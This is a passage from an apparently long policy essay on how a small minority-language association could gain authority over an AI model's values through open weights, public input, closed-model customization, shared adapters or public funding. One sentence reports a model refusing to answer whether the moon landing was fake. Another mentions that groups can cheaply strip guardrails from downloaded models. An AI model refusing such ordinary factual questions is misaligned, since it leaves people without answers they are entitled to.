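Shares do matter for some purposes. A language has only one set of road signs, and a school usually teaches one spelling. If the ministry's assistant writes most of the text that people read in the language, its spelling may win whatever the association's own model does. The assistant's text would also end up in the pretraining data of later models. In disputes like this, if the association gains a little and the ministry gains a lot, the association can end up with less influence than it had when neither of them had a model.

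### When a national model crowds out a local one

The ministry could crowd out the association most directly by offering something almost as good for free. Running and updating the association's model costs $10,300 a year, or about $21 for each of 500 daily users. If the ministry's assistant speaks the language tolerably and comes installed on every school tablet, the association might keep 50 of those users. Its costs would hardly fall, because the engineer would still have to maintain the model, so each remaining user would cost more than $200 a year. Members might reasonably decide to spend the money on evening classes.

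The ministry can also draw away the people a local model needs. It has $35,000 to pay speakers $50 an hour to check answers, while the association asks them to do it for free. In a community of 5,000, perhaps a few dozen people have both the time and the skill. A foundation that once supported small-language projects may conclude that the government has taken care of this one.

Losing its model in this way would not by itself leave the association worse off than under closed weights, since it would then have had no model to lose. It would have wasted the money it had spent but would otherwise be back where it started. Open weights would cause a deeper loss only if the ministry needed them to make its assistant, and the assistant damaged something the association had before, such as the standing of the grandparents' spelling or the income from its schoolbooks. A government rich enough to build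 an assistant from scratch could have done the same damage without open weights.

A state is most likely to retrain a model against a minority's language if it is unfriendly to that minority and too poor to build a model without an open base. A government that had discouraged a language for decades could retrain a Llama or Qwen model to steer parents toward the majority language, and put it in every clinic and school. Closed weights would have made that harder, although a foreign assistant that barely knows the minority language may already be having much the same effect without anyone intending it.

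A friendlier ministry can make the association's work easier by publishing its model's weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists 37 of the 50 government-backed language models as released and another six as announced. Of the released models, 26 have permissive licenses and 11 carry conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. Only three are clearly closed: Brazil's SoberanIA at its launch, an Omani model for internal government use and a Vietnamese administrative pilot.

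If the national model already writes the minority language, the association can start from it and spend fewer volunteer hours correcting invented words. Smaller public bodies have begun to build on national models. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the result does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino didn't need $12 million or have to persuade the Apertus team that its documents mattered. But translation is a narrower job than changing a model's outlook, and a canton has a budget that the association lacks.

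## Other ways to share authority over a model's values

The ministry could train its own model for $12 million or more without anyone else's weights, so open weights are not literally its only option. Some supporters of open weights claim that there is no alternative. The Journal of Democracy introduced Gladstein's essay by calling open-weight models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism", and people who call them the only real devolution in AI make much the same claim about values.

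The association can't do that, but it could give its views to a company that asks for them, customize a closed model, add its values to a model it shares with other groups, or get public help. Like open weights, each option has to let the association decide on its values, put them into effect, keep the result and revise it.

### Public input to a company's model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked members of the American public to write a constitution for a language model. They recruited 1,002 adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

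The participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfill, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

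Software sorted the voters into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree} \mid A) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B)$$

A statement supported by 99% of one group and 40% of the other scores about 0.40, however large the first group is. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723, so even a statement with 90% and 80% support would just miss it. They chose that figure so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

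Multiplying stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but only if the software detects the small group. In a country with 5 million adults, a sample of 1,000 would include one member of the association on average.

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's text put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behavior more often than it prohibited bad behavior.

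The team trained two models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models scored within half a percentage point of each other on general knowledge and on mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. It also answered some questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

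The public's model was worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably in response to the public's request for impartiality. People may well want an assistant that keeps out of politics, so a model can follow the public's wishes while reflecting their opinions less closely. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

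Anthropic kept the final say. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that the company adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed parts of its written rules for models where they differed from public opinion. OpenAI rejected some proposals as too risky, including one for custom political content.

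The association would get training and hosting for free this way, but it couldn't make the decision, keep the result or choose when to reopen the question. If a company promised in advance to adopt every statement that passes the cutoff, the voters as a whole would have real power, but a group with one voter in a thousand would have hardly any.

The method may be more useful to the association among its own members. Huang and colleagues published their voting data and the code they used to create the constitution. The association could hold a similar vote before the general meeting. The two groups that the software finds might then be the two sides in the spelling dispute.

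### Customizing a closed model

With a closed model, the association can still write its own instructions, and it keeps the text whatever happens to the model. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored customers' prompts on its servers, and told customers to move the text into their own software. That would take the engineer an afternoon. But the association can't keep the model itself, and a newer one may interpret the same instructions differently, so members would have to repeat their tests.

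Fine-tuning changes more, and OpenAI is withdrawing it. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform. On July 2, it also excluded organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train new versions until January 6, 2027. The association has never been a customer, so this option is already closed to it.

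Customers can keep using the models they have trained until OpenAI retires the underlying models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI announced that date three months ahead, although it says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

A customer explained what this means in a post on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*. The customer creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 because instructions and looked-up documents didn't give them a consistent enough personality. The association similarly wants an assistant that keeps its outlook even when nobody mentions it.

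Large customers may be able to keep using a retired model. OpenAI says it can reserve capacity for this in some cases, and invites customers to contact its sales team. The ministry could probably negotiate such a deal.

A group could also move to another closed provider, but there are few to choose from. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces. So a policy change at one of them can affect a large share of customers.

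### Local layers on a shared model

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, want to separate a model's abilities from its values. Many groups would use the same capable model, each adding its own layer of values. For example, a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity, and an online community might elect a council to set how strict its assistant is. Groups could also copy a layer, change it and leave, which the authors call the freedom to "fork and exit".

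A layer can be an adapter like the association's, or a separate small model that represents one community and works alongside the large one. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an earlier system of the second kind that lets developers add a community without retraining the large model.

Peter and Devlin also propose community adapters, and compare two imaginary products to show where these would and wouldn't work. One is a video game in which a language model generates the minor characters' dialogue. A community could train an adapter that portrays its own people, license it to the studio and withdraw the license if it disliked the story. Communities wouldn't have to agree with each other, and a faction that disliked its community's adapter could make another.

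The other product is a chatbot that tells voters about an election. Peter and Devlin think some central oversight by the state or an independent body is necessary, because a separate chatbot for each party could create echo chambers. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would help design the chatbot, and a central authority might have to settle what they couldn't agree on. Peter and Devlin warn that this much participation is likely to be expensive, and suggest funding it the way existing voter tools are funded, through public agencies, media companies and non-profits.

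The association could run into this problem if the country held a referendum on which language schools should use. An assistant trained to favor the minority language would be a poor source of neutral information, so it would do better to pass on both campaigns' statements and say which side the association is on.

Cost limits the simpler product too. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that some communities lack the money, time or expertise to train an adapter. Sharing hardware and staff would help. Suppose 20 associations rented one H100 all year and loaded their adapters onto the same 8-billion-parameter base. Each would pay $876. If each had 500 daily users, the chip would finish the day's work in a little over eight hours. Their 20 part-time engineers would cost $304,000 in the first year. The same money would pay for three full-time specialists at the ministry's rates, who could check each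 other's work and keep the project going if one left.

Whether such a layer gives a group lasting authority depends on who holds the shared model. If a company holds it, the layer lasts only as long as the company supports it, and OpenAI's fine-tuning customers recently learned that such support can end. If the associations hold an open model themselves, the layer is safe, but the arrangement is then a good way of using open weights rather than an alternative to them. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments to happen on open-weight models, and they note that few of the institutions they propose have been tried at scale.

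### Public money for training and hosting

Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for what comes after pretraining, including post-training and the daily cost of running models. They say some research funding exists for training, but comparatively little for running finished models. Under their proposal, governments, universities, public utilities and non-profits would host open models, and local communities could adapt them.

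Tan and colleagues point to existing programs. India's IndiaAI and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource contract private companies to supply models and computing power. Universities in New York State work together in Empire AI, and Japan provides computing through a public system called ABCI. Tan and colleagues don't say how much a small group could get from any of these programs or on what conditions.

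Free computing power would reduce the association's $16,700 first-year bill by only 9%, since generating answers, training and hosting account for about $1,500 of it. The association needs an engineer far more. New Zealand's grant to Te Hiku Media shows that a government will sometimes pay a small group to do this kind of work itself.

The obvious risk is that whoever pays for a model will want a say in its values. Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be inefficient and that narrow interests can capture them. They reply that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN show how to design against capture. These examples are better evidence against inefficiency than against political control. A government would have more reason to interfere with the association's assistant than with GPS, because the assistant might advise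 parents against the ministry's schools.

A funder could gain control without censoring anything. In the second year of a grant, an official might suggest that the assistant use only the school spelling, and a board that needs the money for its engineer would probably agree. Grants that run for several years, from a body separate from the ministry, would make this harder. Open weights would also help, because an association with its own copies of the base and the adapter could keep the model even if it refused and lost the money.

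### A duty to help, and the risk of dependence

People usually cite subsidiarity to keep larger bodies out of smaller ones' affairs, but the principle also calls for helping the smaller ones. Pope Pius XI set out both parts in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), an encyclical (a papal letter on doctrine). He called it an injustice to give a larger body work that smaller ones can do, and wrote that every social activity ought to "furnish help to the members of the body social" and never destroy or absorb them.

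Pius XI also accepted that, as conditions change, only large associations can do some things that small ones used to do. Pretraining is a good example of such large-scale work. The association can agree on ten statements and judge whether an answer sounds right, but it can't train a base model and can barely pay an engineer. If the ministry takes over the whole project for that reason, it also takes away the work the association does well. On this argument, the ministry should supply the base model, the hosting or the engineer and leave the ten statements to the members.

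He also argued, on practical grounds, that a state can do its own work better if it leaves lesser matters to smaller groups. The ministry's staff, for example, would no longer have to rule on the spelling of "tap".

The argument doesn't establish how much help a group can claim. Pius XI was writing about workers, trades and the state in 1931, and a chess club could use his words to ask for its own assistant. A language association probably has a stronger claim, because its members can't get the service elsewhere and their children may lose the language. According to a commentary on Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, an earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova*, applied subsidiarity to AI and called for regulatory decisions at several levels of society. That supports sharing decisions more clearly than sharing money.

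Governments may prefer to apply only the free half of subsidiarity, which is leaving smaller groups alone. The Jesuit Social Research Institute's *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity* objects that people have wrongly invoked the principle to justify cutting welfare programs. A minister who told the association that it needs no support, because anyone can download Qwen for free, would be making the same mistake.

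Critics of aid reply that it makes small groups dependent. After three years of grants, the association might have an engineer it can't afford and members who have never had to decide whether the assistant is worth $2 a year to them. It might also be better at writing grant applications than at training models. When the government changes and the grant ends, the association would lose the assistant.

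That is a good reason to choose the kind of help carefully, but a weak reason to refuse it. The association already depends on Alibaba or Meta for its base model and on a hosting company to run it. Aid that trains the engineer or pays for test questions leaves the group better able to manage alone. The ministry could also match what members raise. Each later year costs $10,300, so members would pay about $1 each and the ministry would add the same. If the ministry stopped, the fee would rise to about $2. If members wouldn't pay even $1, the ministry would have good reason to stop.

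### Harm to people outside the group

Local control can also hurt people who have no part in it. A community might train its assistant to tell teenagers that the families in the next village are thieves, or to help landlords turn those families away. Peter and Devlin warn against a naive relativism that treats every community's morals as equally valid, because people can use it to defend oppression as culture. They think groups that advocate violence arguably shouldn't get a platform, and that game studios may have to moderate what the community-trained characters say.

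Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a central body can set at least some safety limits but can't define a good life for everyone, because that depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs. A central rule could therefore forbid help with violence or fraud and leave the parent's question about language to the association.

This division seems broadly right to me only if the central list stays short, and somebody still has to decide what goes on it. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that Chinese law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values. A government that can define safety that broadly has taken back most of the authority it devolved. It could easily forbid the association's preference for its own language as a threat to national unity, even though that preference harms nobody in the next village.

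This objection applies more strongly to open weights than to any other option. A company can refuse to host a hateful adapter, and a public funder can stop paying for one, but nobody can switch off a copy on a private computer. The law can still punish people who use a model to incite violence, though this works better against a registered association with an address than against an anonymous group. Developers can also leave dangerous technical knowledge out of the pretraining data, which makes that knowledge harder for any group to add later. Neither measure does much to prevent contempt for the neighbors, which takes no special knowledge.

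Refusing to give the association weights wouldn't protect those neighbors much either, because hostile groups can already download capable models and cheaply strip the guardrails. The objection is stronger against releasing future models that could do much greater damage, but the association hardly needs those models to write notices about the water.

### What "only" gets right

Authority can be real even if somebody can take it back, though supporters of open weights might disagree. The British government suspended Northern Ireland's assembly in 2002 and restored it in 2007, but the assembly made real decisions both before and after the suspension. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's fine-tuning customers had some authority over their models' values until the company began to withdraw it. Participants in Anthropic's public input process had less, because Anthropic never handed over the decision.

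The word "only" is accurate about keeping a retrained model. Every affordable option that lets the association do this against the wishes of a company or a funder uses open weights. On the other three questions, an instruction, a federation or a grant can work as well as open weights or better.

| Route | Decide | Carry out | Keep | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public input to a company's model | Members propose and vote, the company decides | The company does the work | No | When the company asks again |
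| Instruction on a closed model | Yes, within the company's rules | Yes, at almost no cost | The text, but not the model | Yes, at any time |
| Fine-tuning at OpenAI | Yes, within the company's rules | Closed to new customers | Until OpenAI retires the base | Not after January 6, 2027 |
| Local layer on a company's model | Yes, within the company's rules | With the company's tools | While the company supports it | While the company supports it |
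| Local layer on a shared open model | Yes | Yes, with shared staff | Yes, with its own copies | Yes, but the groups choose the base together |
| Publicly funded open model | Yes, unless the funder sets conditions | Yes, with paid staff | The model, but perhaps not the hosting | While the money lasts |
| Open weights without help | Yes | $16,700 and 177 volunteer hours | Yes, if it can pay for hosting | $10,300 and 65 volunteer hours a year |
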